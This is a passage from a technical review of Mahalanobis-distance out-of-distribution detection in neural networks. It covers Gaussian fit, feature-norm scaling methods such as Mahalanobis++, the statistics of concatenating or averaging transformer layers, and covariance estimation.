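To find out why Mahalanobis distance worked much better with some networks than others, Müller and Hein applied the plots, norms and covariance comparison to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% classification accuracy, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs from which its makers had removed ImageNet classes. ViT-B, another vision transformer, was less accurate (84.5%) but had an FPR95 of only 31.3%. It was trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

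The norms of SwinV2-B's features varied much more, both within and between classes, than norms simulated from the fitted Gaussians. Quantile plots along three directions showed heavy tails for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3-B, another transformer. The augreg ViT's quantiles were close to the Gaussian line, and its norms were roughly as expected from a Gaussian. The squared variance deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT, so the variance of a class typically differed from the shared variance by about 50% in the first two networks and 22% in the third (the square roots of these values).

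In SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors got higher distances, whether or not they were OOD. Müller and Hein then multiplied the OOD features by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The detector accepted no OOD images when their features were twice the original length, and accepted all of them at any length from about half the original down to zero.

This failure could occur even if the features were Gaussian. The D² of ID inputs averages about d, which comes entirely from their variation around the class mean. The zero vector has no such variation, so its D² is the squared whitened length of the nearest class mean, and the detector accepts it whenever that length is below the threshold. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, a D² far below d is as unusual as one far above it, but the detector scores an input with such a low D² as more in-distribution than a typical ID input.

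The weakness also explains some odd errors on synthetic images. Black or single-colour images produce small activations, and so short feature vectors. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 5 of 17 simple kinds of synthetic image with a ConvNeXtV2 network, on 10 with SwinV2 and on 14 with a ViT pre-trained on images and captions.

### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before estimating the means and covariance. Failures on the synthetic images fell to zero for all three networks. The quantile plots became straighter, and the variance deviation fell to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and 0.15 for DeiT3-B. When the detector rejected 5% of ID images, the rejected images came from 728 classes instead of 634. Random rejections would have come from over 900 classes, so some classes still fitted better than others.

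Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, mean FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. On NINCO alone, FPR95 for the plain distance fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. For eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

A nearest-neighbour score, which uses distances to stored training inputs and fits no distribution, had a mean FPR95 of 48.9% across the 44 ImageNet models, worse than even the plain Mahalanobis distance. On SwinV2-B, where the Gaussian fits badly, nearest neighbours reached 40.0%, compared with 41.6% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 26.7% for Mahalanobis++. The nearest-neighbour score already used unit-length vectors, so scaling cannot explain why Mahalanobis++ did better. Whitening is a more likely reason, since the nearest-neighbour score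 lacks it.

Scaling made three of the 44 models worse. FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0% for a ResNet-50, from 25.7% to 28.3% for the augreg ViT-B, and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the larger augreg ViT-L. The two ViTs' norms already varied little, so scaling had little to correct. Training matters more than architecture here. The augreg2 model started from the same pre-trained network as the augreg ViT-B but was fine-tuned differently. Its norms varied widely, and scaling lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

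Müller and Hein attribute the poor results of the plain distance to violations of the Gaussian model, but their own figures only partly support this. The table gives the variance deviation and the mean FPR95 over the five OOD datasets for seven networks of similar size, before and after scaling.

| Network | Variance deviation | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% → 28.3% |
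| ViT-B, miil | 0.12 → 0.09 | 47.1% → 30.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% → 38.2% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 → 0.14 | 25.5% → 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% → 21.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% → 32.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% → 26.7% |

Before scaling, ConvNeXtV2-B had one of the largest deviations and the best FPR95. The miil model, another ViT-B with its own training recipe, had a small deviation and one of the worst FPR95 values. Across the 11 networks for which Müller and Hein report both figures, the correlation between deviation and plain FPR95 is about 0.1. The networks differ in many other ways, so this does not show unequal covariances are harmless. But scaling also changes the tails and removes the advantage of short OOD vectors, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

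Poor detection is also not evidence by itself that features are non-Gaussian. In *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021) simulated two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated features and a shifted Gaussian cluster of OOD inputs. With 1,000 features and 1,000 training points per class, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance dropped to about 50%, while that of a score based on local density stayed above 80%. The Mahalanobis failure must have had another cause, because the Gaussian assumption held exactly in this simulation.

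### Adjustable scaling and local geometry

If scaling helps because it makes features more Gaussian, the same amount of scaling should suit most networks. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested a continuous range by replacing each feature vector z with

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

Dividing a feature vector z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its norm to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. A negative β exaggerates differences in norm. The best β varied widely across networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative.

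Janiak and colleagues relate performance to two properties of the ID features. Local intrinsic dimension, m, is the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. In m-dimensional data, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r^m. The estimate uses the distances r₁, …, r₅₀ to the 50 nearest neighbours of a point,

m = −1 / [average of log(r_j/r₅₀)],

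averaged over the dataset. The second property is the spectral slope, s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that the variance falls quickly from one direction to the next.

Networks with a smaller product m|s| tended to detect OOD inputs better. The proposed explanation is that when data vary locally in few directions, an OOD input has few ways to stand out, so the classes must be more compact to compensate.

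Janiak and colleagues also use this product to choose β without any OOD data. They compute m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and choose the most pronounced turning point inside that range. For most networks this turning point is a maximum, although smaller products predict better detection across networks. They acknowledge that the two patterns need not agree, so the selection rule is mostly empirical.

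On 12 ImageNet transformers and five OOD datasets, mean FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% for Mahalanobis++, 35.3% with the selected β and 40.1% for nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis++, which scales features to unit length, helped much less than it did across Müller and Hein's 44 models. It again hurt two ViTs pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, raising their FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%. The selected β avoided nearly all of this increase, with 35.8% and 25.3%, but it did worse than Mahalanobis++ on one EVA02 model, with 39.5% against 38.2%.

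### Why a wrong model can still detect OOD inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the score works at all, since they considered a tied covariance implausible. A softmax classifier compares feature vectors with class weights through inner products, so the angle of a vector largely determines its class. Classes therefore tend to stretch outward from the origin in different directions, and one covariance matrix cannot describe them all. Kamoi and Kobayashi found this pattern in a network with only two final features, trained on handwritten digits.

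They argue that the score still works because it relies mostly on the low-variance directions, which the classifier hardly uses and where OOD inputs vary more than the training data. On their CIFAR-10 network, the class-based distance detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.05% on principal components 10 to 512, but only 88.09% on the first nine. Euclidean distance from the mean, which depends mostly on the high-variance directions, reached 89.33%. With all 512 components, the class-based distance only matched the 93.92% of the single Gaussian fitted to all ten classes.

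Some departures from a Gaussian distribution harm such a score much more than others. Suppose OOD inputs have twice the ID variance in each of 500 whitened directions. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, D² is about 500 ± 32 (mean ± standard deviation) for ID inputs and 1,000 ± 63 for OOD inputs, which separates them almost perfectly. If the coordinates are still independent but each has a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, their heavy tails mostly average out and the AUROC stays above 99%. The AUROC falls to about 77% if each input instead has one random factor that scales all its coordinates together, as in a multivariate t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

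Quantile plots along the coordinate axes would look the same in both cases, but the norms would differ greatly. This reconciles Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation with Müller and Hein's results. A score summed over hundreds of directions can still work when the coordinates are non-Gaussian, but it works less well when the length of the whole vector varies, and dividing by the norm removes that variation.

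Newer results support Kamoi and Kobayashi only for some networks. Janiak and colleagues recomputed FPR95 using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. One ViT detected best with mainly the low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi would expect. Some other networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions. Relative Mahalanobis distance also improves detection for some networks by reducing the influence of directions that carry no signal.

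If the distance mostly ignores what the classifier uses, adding that information back should help. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, do this, though they give a different motivation. They observed that an ID input usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD input has more even distances. Their score starts from Mahalanobis++ and adds a reward for uneven distances:

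S(x) = −min over c of D_c²(x) + α · Var_c[D_c²(x)].

A high S means a familiar input, Var_c is the variance across classes, and α is the weight given to that variance. Distances of 40, 90, 90 and 90 to four classes have a variance of 469, while distances of 40, 50, 50 and 50 have a variance of only 19, although the nearest distance is 40 in both cases.

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancels out of this variance, as it does in the softmax, so the variance depends on x only through the linear logits of a tied-Gaussian classifier. It therefore measures how strongly the classifier distinguishes between classes, information that Kamoi and Kobayashi found is largely missing from the distance.

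With ImageNet as training data, mean FPR95 across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B was 62.9% for the plain distance, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for MahaVar. Adding the variance term without scaling the features gave 52.3%. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 59.9%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 90.7% to 70.3% with scaling and to 68.0% with the variance term as well. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar reached 45.6%, but several logit-based scores did better, the best at 39.8%.

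Kim and Yoon's theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, an arrangement that networks approach late in training. For C classes, this takes at least C − 1 dimensions. ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes, too few for this arrangement, and the method improved its AUROC by only 0.3 points over Mahalanobis++, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two networks. The method also needs some OOD data, since Kim and Yoon tuned α on a validation set that contains it.

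Kamoi and Kobayashi had earlier combined their single-Gaussian distance with ODIN, the refined softmax score, using several layers and tuning the combination on images of house numbers. This raised the AUROC on small ImageNet photographs from 89.4% to 96.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 85.1% to 70.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Classifier information can help, but a weighting tuned on one kind of OOD input may fail on another.

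### Networks trained to have Gaussian features

One can also train a network so that its features fit a Gaussian model better. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) does this for an anomaly detector by penalising features whose mean differs from 0 or whose variance differs from 1. This penalty is too weak to make the features Gaussian, since a feature that takes the values 1 and −1 equally often also has mean 0 and variance 1.

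Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) trains an image network without labels by making its features agree for different crops of the same picture. A penalty called SIGReg sets a stricter target by pushing the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. It projects each batch of features onto random directions and applies the Epps–Pulley normality test to each projection.

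Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the resulting features are still not isotropic Gaussian. They optimised batches of 256 vectors with 64 features to minimise the penalty while occupying only 48 dimensions. The test accepted every such batch as Gaussian, and it still accepted 90% of batches that occupied only 32 dimensions. Testing more random directions did not help, although larger batches did.

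The training objective also conflicts with the Gaussian target. A vector is isotropic Gaussian exactly when three conditions hold: its norm has the distribution that standard normal coordinates would give, its direction is uniform, and the two are independent. When the crops of an ambiguous image disagree, the network can reduce its error by shortening their vectors, which makes norm depend on direction. Das and Chaudhari developed a penalty that enforces only the first two conditions. The features closest to Gaussian were not the most useful for classification. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 81.0% with their penalty, 80.0% when they also enforced independence, and 78.9% with SIGReg.

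Das and Chaudhari trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with a refined version of this penalty and used the norm of its feature vector to detect unusual images. Ambiguous images have short vectors, so they expected OOD images to have them too, and rejected images whose norm was too small. If the norm of the 256 features has the intended distribution, a threshold of about 14.8 rejects 5% of ID images, so it can be set without held-out data. The AUROC was 99% for ImageNet pictures reduced to coarse 8 × 8 blocks and between 80% and 95% for galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. The test missed mild blur and changes in contrast, which the network had been trained to ignore.

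Mahalanobis distance from a single mean would do very badly on these features. Their mean is close to zero and their covariance is close to the identity matrix, so D² is nearly the squared norm, and the shortest vectors would score as the most normal. The AUROC would be about 1% on the coarse pictures and 5% to 20% on the galaxies and medical images. OOD inputs can have norms above or below the ID range. In many of Müller and Hein's networks, natural OOD photographs had longer vectors than ID images, and synthetic noise had shorter ones.

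## What concatenating or averaging layers does to the shape of the distribution

The features from two layers can each be exactly Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. The distribution after concatenation or averaging depends on how the layers vary together, which cannot be determined by checking each layer separately. The examples below use exact means and covariances, so they are free of sampling error.

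### Joint and marginal normality

Let a and b be the feature vectors that two layers produce for the same input. The distribution of a alone is a marginal distribution, and the distribution of the pair (a, b) is the joint distribution. If the joint distribution is Gaussian, the concatenation is Gaussian by definition, and the average is Gaussian because any linear map of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian.

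However, Gaussian marginals do not imply a Gaussian joint distribution. *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables* (Rosenthal, 2005) gives a short counterexample, which StatProofBook's *Marginally normal does not imply jointly normal* turns into a formal proof. Let X be standard normal, let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X, and let Y = SX. Flipping the sign of a standard normal variable leaves its distribution unchanged, so Y is also standard normal, and X and Y are uncorrelated. Their average is X when S = +1 and 0 when S = −1, so it equals 0 with probability 1/2, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable.

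If X and Y were features of two layers, an input with x = 4 would have a D² of 16 at either layer. After averaging, its D² would be 32 if S = +1 and 0 if S = −1. Concatenation still ranks inputs by how extreme they are, because the covariance matrix of (X, Y) is the identity and so D² = x² + y² = 2x². The only error is in the chi-squared threshold, which flags 8.3% of inputs when set to flag 5%.

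The random sign isn't essential. Let Y equal X when |X| is at most 1.54, and −X otherwise. Y is also standard normal, and this cut-off makes it uncorrelated with X. The average equals X for the central 88% of inputs and 0 for the outer 12%, so an averaging detector would give its lowest score to every input more than 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. A trained network is unlikely to compute this function, but quantile plots of the two layers would not reveal it if one did.

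### The squared distance after concatenation

The D² of a concatenated vector splits into two parts. Write Σ_aa and Σ_bb for the covariance matrices of the two layers, Σ_ba for the matrix of covariances between features of b and features of a, and Σ_ab for its transpose. The best linear prediction of b from a is

b̂ = μ_b + Σ_baΣ_aa⁻¹(a − μ_a),

and r = b − b̂ is what remains of b after that prediction. The covariance of r with a is Σ_ba − Σ_baΣ_aa⁻¹Σ_aa = 0, and the covariance matrix of r is

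R = Σ_bb − Σ_baΣ_aa⁻¹Σ_ab.

Replacing (a, b) by (a, r) is an invertible linear change of coordinates plus a constant, so it leaves D² unchanged. In the new coordinates the two parts are uncorrelated, and the inverse covariance matrix consists of Σ_aa⁻¹ and R⁻¹ in separate blocks. Therefore

D²(a, b) = D²(a) + rᵀR⁻¹r.

The first term is the distance at layer a alone. The second is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the remainder r, and its average over the training data is d_b, the number of features in b. If the layers are equally wide, the remainder contributes half of the total on average, even when it accounts for only a tiny share of b's variance.

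That share can be tiny. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) predicted each layer of several decoders (language models that generate text, such as GPT and Llama) from the layer before it, using the best linear map. These maps explained about 99% of the variance. If the remaining 1% fills all directions of the second layer, whitening enlarges it until it counts as much as the whole first layer.

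If the pair were jointly Gaussian, this weighting would be correct for ranking inputs by density, because r would have the same Gaussian distribution for every value of a. Without joint normality, r is only guaranteed to be uncorrelated with a, so its mean and spread can change with a, while D² uses the same R for every value. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, one of the decoders Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, the prediction errors had a long-tailed distribution, with large errors on a few tokens. This suggests that the part of the data that concatenation enlarges most is also far from Gaussian.

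Razzhigaev and colleagues did not test encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fitted linear maps to BERT's feed-forward sublayers, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, using almost 900,000 token vectors. The maps left between 30% and 60% of the variance in the sublayers' output unexplained. This result is not directly comparable with the figure from Razzhigaev and colleagues, which includes the copy of its input that each transformer layer adds to its output. That copy is perfectly linear, and when they subtracted it, their decoders also became much less linear.

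Concatenating layers can work under a Gaussian model, as in image inspection. *PaDiM* (2020) concatenates features from several layers of a convolutional network at each position in an image and fits one Gaussian per position. It reports that modelling the correlations between layers helps locate defects. According to *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), PaDiM adds 0.01 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix to make it invertible. This also limits how much D² enlarges deviations in low-variance directions. A direction with variance 0.0001 gets a weight of about 99 instead of 10,000.

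### A worked example with a ReLU

Suppose one layer has a single feature X with a standard normal distribution, and the next layer applies a ReLU, so that Y = max(0, X). Then Y has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, and its covariance with X is ½. The best linear prediction of Y is 0.399 + x/2, which leaves

r = max(0, x) − x/2 − 0.399 = |x|/2 − 0.399.

The variance of r is 0.341 minus the 0.25 that the prediction explains, or 0.0908 before rounding. On the points that can occur,

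D² = x² + (|x|/2 − 0.399)²/0.0908.

| x | First term | Remainder term | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| ±1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| ±2 | 4 | 3.98 | 7.98 |
| ±3 | 9 | 13.3 | 22.3 |

The most likely value of X is 0, but its D² is 1.75, higher than the 1.11 for the less likely value 1. The D² at x = 0 is higher than at every other value with |x| below 1.17, a range that covers 76% of inputs. The fitted Gaussian is centred at (0, 0.399), where D² is 0, but no input produces that point because the ReLU turns x = 0 into y = 0.

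The wrong ordering occurs only in the middle of the distribution. Beyond |x| = 1.17, D² rises steadily with |x|. A threshold set on held-out scores to flag 5% of inputs would flag those with |x| above 1.96, as it would with X alone. The error could lower AUROC if OOD inputs fell in the middle, but it would not change which inputs this detector rejects.

The errors add up when there are many features. Concatenating 500 independent copies of the pair gives a vector with 1,000 features. The D² of in-distribution inputs still averages 1,000, but its standard deviation is 67 instead of the 45 expected for a Gaussian. A chi-squared threshold meant to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs would flag about 13%. The extra spread also makes it harder to recognise OOD inputs whose D² is only moderately high.

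A ReLU can also break the assumption that classes share one covariance matrix. Suppose X has variance 1 in two classes, with mean 3 in the first and −3 in the second, and Y is the ReLU of X. The ReLU leaves nearly all of the first class unchanged and sets nearly all of the second to zero, so the covariance of X and Y is 0.999 in the first class and 0.001 in the second. A tied covariance is therefore badly wrong for the pair, even though it is exactly right for X alone. More generally, classes that share a covariance matrix after concatenation must share one at each layer, but sharing one at each layer does not guarantee that the covariances between layers are the same across classes.

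### Whether a later layer adds information

In an ordinary feed-forward network, each layer is a fixed function of the complete layer before it. Two inputs with identical activations in one layer, whether ID or OOD, therefore have identical activations in every later layer. Combining a later layer with a complete earlier one adds no information, but it changes how much each difference between inputs contributes to the distance.

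The same fact rules out an exactly Gaussian joint distribution for complete layers of a nonlinear network. If a and b are jointly Gaussian, b varies around its linear prediction from a with the same covariance R for every value of a. If a also determines b completely, R must be zero, so b must be a linear function of a, and the concatenated covariance matrix then has no inverse.

Changing the metric can still help detection. The linear prediction is fitted to the training data, so the remainder is large for inputs where the network's function departs from that fit. In the ReLU example, an OOD input at x = 3 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 22.3, of which 13.3 comes from the remainder. For an OOD input where the prediction still holds, the remainder adds little, and the extra variation among ID inputs may then make that input harder to detect.

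Most detectors do not use complete layers, which weakens the argument considerably. Colombo and colleagues represent a text by one vector per layer, although a transformer layer produces a vector for every token. BERT uses attention to compute the start marker's vector in layer 12 from the vectors of all tokens in layer 11. The marker's layer 11 vector therefore does not determine its layer 12 vector, which may contain new information about the text. Similarly, when a detector averages each layer of an image network over all positions in the picture, the average from one layer does not determine the next, because the next layer also depends on how the features were arranged. The joint distribution of such partial features can therefore be Gaussian, though nothing guarantees it.

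*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that decoder language models map different prompts to different hidden states. If so, a single layer's vector is in principle enough to identify the text. A detector based on D² cannot fully use this information, because two texts with different vectors can be the same distance from the mean. A layer can therefore contain the information needed to recognise an OOD input without the Mahalanobis distance responding to it, and concatenating layers can change that response even when it adds no information.

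### What averaging hides

Colombo and colleagues average layers position by position, which is possible because all layers of a transformer encoder have the same width. For L layers with d features each, the average is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L)/L.

Suppose an OOD input differs from an ID input by a shift δ₁ in the first layer, δ₂ in the second, and so on. If these shifts add up to zero, m is the same for both inputs, and no score computed from m can distinguish them. The first L − 1 shifts can take any values as long as the last one cancels their sum, so the shifts that leave m unchanged form a subspace of (L − 1)d dimensions. For BERT-base, this is 11 × 768 = 8,448 of the 9,216 dimensions.

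The decomposition of D² shows what is lost. The vector (m, x₂, …, x_L) is an invertible linear function of the concatenated layers, so

D²(x₁, …, x_L) = D²(m) + D² of what remains of the other layers after linear prediction from m.

With exact covariances, an input's squared distance after averaging is never larger than after concatenation. Averaging can still raise AUROC if OOD and ID inputs look alike in the part of the features it discards, because dropping that part removes noise.

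Averaging can lose a lot of information when layers are correlated. Suppose two layers have one feature each, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Their average has variance 0.95, while half their difference has variance 0.05. An input at (1, 1) has a D² of 1.05 with either concatenation or averaging. An input at (1, −1), which breaks the usual agreement between the layers, has a D² of 20 after concatenation and 0 after averaging. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier, the directions most useful for detecting OOD inputs also had low variance.

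In some transformers the average has a simple interpretation. GPT-2 and Llama keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds an update to it. If the vector starts as h₀ and layer k adds u_k, averaging the results of L layers gives

m = h₀ + u₁ + ((L − 1)/L)u₂ + … + (1/L)u_L.

With 12 layers, the average gives the first update its full weight and the last a weight of 1/12. An input that looks unusual only at the last layer would be hard to detect from this average unless the last update were large.

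### Layer norms and outlier dimensions

An average of layers depends on the scale of each layer, whereas D² after concatenation does not. If two layers are uncorrelated and one has 4.3 times the standard deviation of the other, the larger accounts for 95% of the variance of their average. Whitening the average cannot restore the smaller layer, because averaging has already combined the two.

Layer scales differ greatly in some language models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the norm of the residual stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base between the first and last layers it analysed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B and explains why it happens. These models normalise the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream itself, so the stream's norm grows as updates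 accumulate. Training can then give later layers larger weights, which lets them keep changing the longer vector.

BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each addition, which limits how much the scale of their vectors varies. In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) compared six models on about 12 million token vectors from books. They found that norms vary less in BERT and RoBERTa than in GPT-2, and attribute this to where the normalisation is placed. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found similar norms across BERT's layers. In XLNet, the norms were very uneven, and the input layer's vectors were far shorter than the rest. Colombo and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so differences in layer scale probably do not explain much of their result.

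Norms are only a rough guide to a layer's influence on D², because subtracting the mean removes any part of the vector that all inputs share. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira separate the two parts using the fact that, for any set of vectors, the average squared norm equals the squared norm of the mean plus the total variance. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, the token "once" had an average squared norm of 494.1, of which 254.2 was variance. The token "winked" had almost the same average, 485.6, but a variance of only 81.1. When normalisation holds the average squared norm nearly constant, groups with a mean closer to the origin must vary more. If the same happens with classes of texts, a tied covariance will not fit them all. In GPT-2, variance grew with depth but shrank as a share of the squared norm, so the growth in norm overstates how much the later layers dominate an average.

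Individual features can also be out of proportion to the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five "rogue dimensions" out of 768 dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. One feature in XLNet's final layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they removed a single feature from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities between tokens explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones.

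These features hold a smaller share of the variance than such results might suggest. In a more recent set of language models, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five about 19%. Part of the difference arises because a feature's distance from zero affects cosine similarity but not variance.

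Averaging layers may not cancel the outliers, because a feature that is extreme in the same direction in every layer stays extreme in the average. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found outlier dimensions in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa and traced them partly to the vectors that encode a token's position. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes them to large scaling factors and biases in the same dimension throughout the model.

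Whitening keeps an outlier dimension from dominating D² but does not make its distribution Gaussian. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and a token's position in the text, so their values may form separate groups. Outlier dimensions are therefore a serious problem for unscaled distances but a smaller one for Mahalanobis distance, where they matter mainly if their distributions are irregular.

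### When averages tend towards a Gaussian

The central limit theorem is a good reason to expect averaging to make features more Gaussian. The average of many independent variables of similar size is approximately normal, whatever their individual shapes. For example, suppose the same feature in each of 12 layers has a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. If the layers are independent, the average has a kurtosis of 3.5.

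But if one random factor scales all of an input's layers together, as in a multivariate t distribution, the average has a kurtosis of 9, the same as a single layer, however many layers are averaged. Such a factor could arise if unusual but valid inputs produced stronger activations throughout the network. The layers can be uncorrelated and still share this factor, so a lack of correlation is not enough for the central limit theorem to apply.

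A second argument comes from random projections. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, prove that most projections of a high-dimensional distribution onto a few directions look like a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in scale. The scales follow the distribution of ‖X‖/√D, where X is a draw from the original distribution, which has mean zero and D dimensions. If the norm is nearly constant, the mixture is close to a single Gaussian. In one of their examples, the data are the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex (the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron), and a random two-dimensional projection of them looks just like a sample from a Gaussian.

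This tendency, which *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) calls the Diaconis–Freedman effect, applies when data with many dimensions are projected onto only a few. The error bound of Dasgupta and colleagues grows with d²/D, where D is the original number of dimensions and d is the number after projection. Averaging BERT-base's layers reduces 9,216 dimensions to 768, and 768²/9,216 is 64, far too large for the bound to be informative. Averaging is also a fixed projection rather than a random one. The theorem excludes strongly elongated distributions and those with well-separated clusters, although one can apply it to each cluster separately.

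*Random projections beyond zero overlap* (2023) shows that random projections look Gaussian only if the norm of a draw and the inner product of two independent draws are both nearly constant. In some networks, feature norms are not nearly constant. In the SwinV2-B image classifier that Müller and Hein examined, they varied far more than a Gaussian allows, so a typical random projection of its features should still have heavy tails.

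Random projections can also make a distribution look more Gaussian than it is. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, reports that values in the residual stream have a kurtosis far from the Gaussian value of 3, but almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. Each new coordinate is a mixture of hundreds of old ones, so the individual coordinates look Gaussian even though the joint distribution keeps its shape. The rotation doesn't change D², so it doesn't correct any misordering of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly found that random projections of images of the digit 1, news articles and speech recordings looked like mixtures of Gaussians, but projections onto the main principal components did not.

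How much averaging helps therefore depends on how strongly the layers are correlated. If the same feature has variance 1 in each of 12 layers and every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the average is 0.91, compared with 0.08 for independent layers. By that measure, the 12 layers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, so the central limit theorem gives almost no reason to expect the average to be more Gaussian than a single layer. Decoders seem close to this case, since Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer adds only a small update relative to the residual stream and that representations in neighbouring layers point in nearly the same direction.

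The updates may depend on each other less than the layers do. *How to Dissect a Muppet* cites earlier findings that some transformer layers can be swapped, or extra computation inserted between them, as a sign that the layers' computations are partly independent. If so, a sum of updates could be closer to a Gaussian than any one of them. But in a model with a residual stream, the last layer is already such a sum, so averaging the layers would bring little further improvement.

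No published study appears to have tested concatenated or averaged layers for normality. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* comes closest. It applied the Henze–Zirkler test, a test of joint normality, to vectors of ten logits for handwritten digits. The test rejected normality for all ten digits, but the logits come from a single layer. Theory supports the suggestion by Colombo and colleagues that the Gaussian assumption is too strong for merged layers, but the suggestion still needs a direct test. Comparing the D² values of held-out inputs with the chi-squared distribution, first for each layer and then for the merged features, would show whether merging makes the fit worse.

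## Estimating the covariance of combined features

A detector has to estimate the mean and covariance from training data. When layers are concatenated, the estimate can be so poor that Mahalanobis distance fails even if the features are exactly Gaussian. A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. For one layer of BERT-base, with 768 features, that is 295,296 entries. For all 12 layers concatenated, with 9,216 features, it is about 42.5 million. Averaging the layers keeps the vector at 768 features, so the estimation is no harder than for a single layer.

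### When the matrix has no inverse

A covariance matrix estimated from n training inputs with a single mean has rank at most n − 1. Concatenating BERT-base's 12 layers gives a vector of length 9,216, so inverting its covariance matrix requires at least 9,217 training inputs, plus one for each additional class mean. With fewer, the estimated variance is zero in some directions. Colombo and colleagues point out that the computation needed to invert the matrix also grows with the cube of the vector's length, so concatenating 12 layers multiplies it by 1,728.

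Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested how much the number of samples alone matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise what users of a voice assistant want, with five example sentences for each of 12 intents. They then kept the network fixed and changed only the sample used to compute the covariance of its 768 last-layer features. With 60 sentences, the AUROC for detecting requests outside the 12 intents was 85.0%. With about 30,000, it was 98.9%, close to the 99.8% of a network trained on the full dataset.

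Most of the improvement came within the first 400 sentences, when the matrix still had no inverse and Talur and colleagues were using a substitute for the inverse. The useful variation in these features probably lay in far fewer than 768 directions. Part of the gain may also have come about because a network fine-tuned on 60 sentences can place them unusually close to their class means, which makes them a poor sample of how new sentences vary.

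### Why new inputs look too far away

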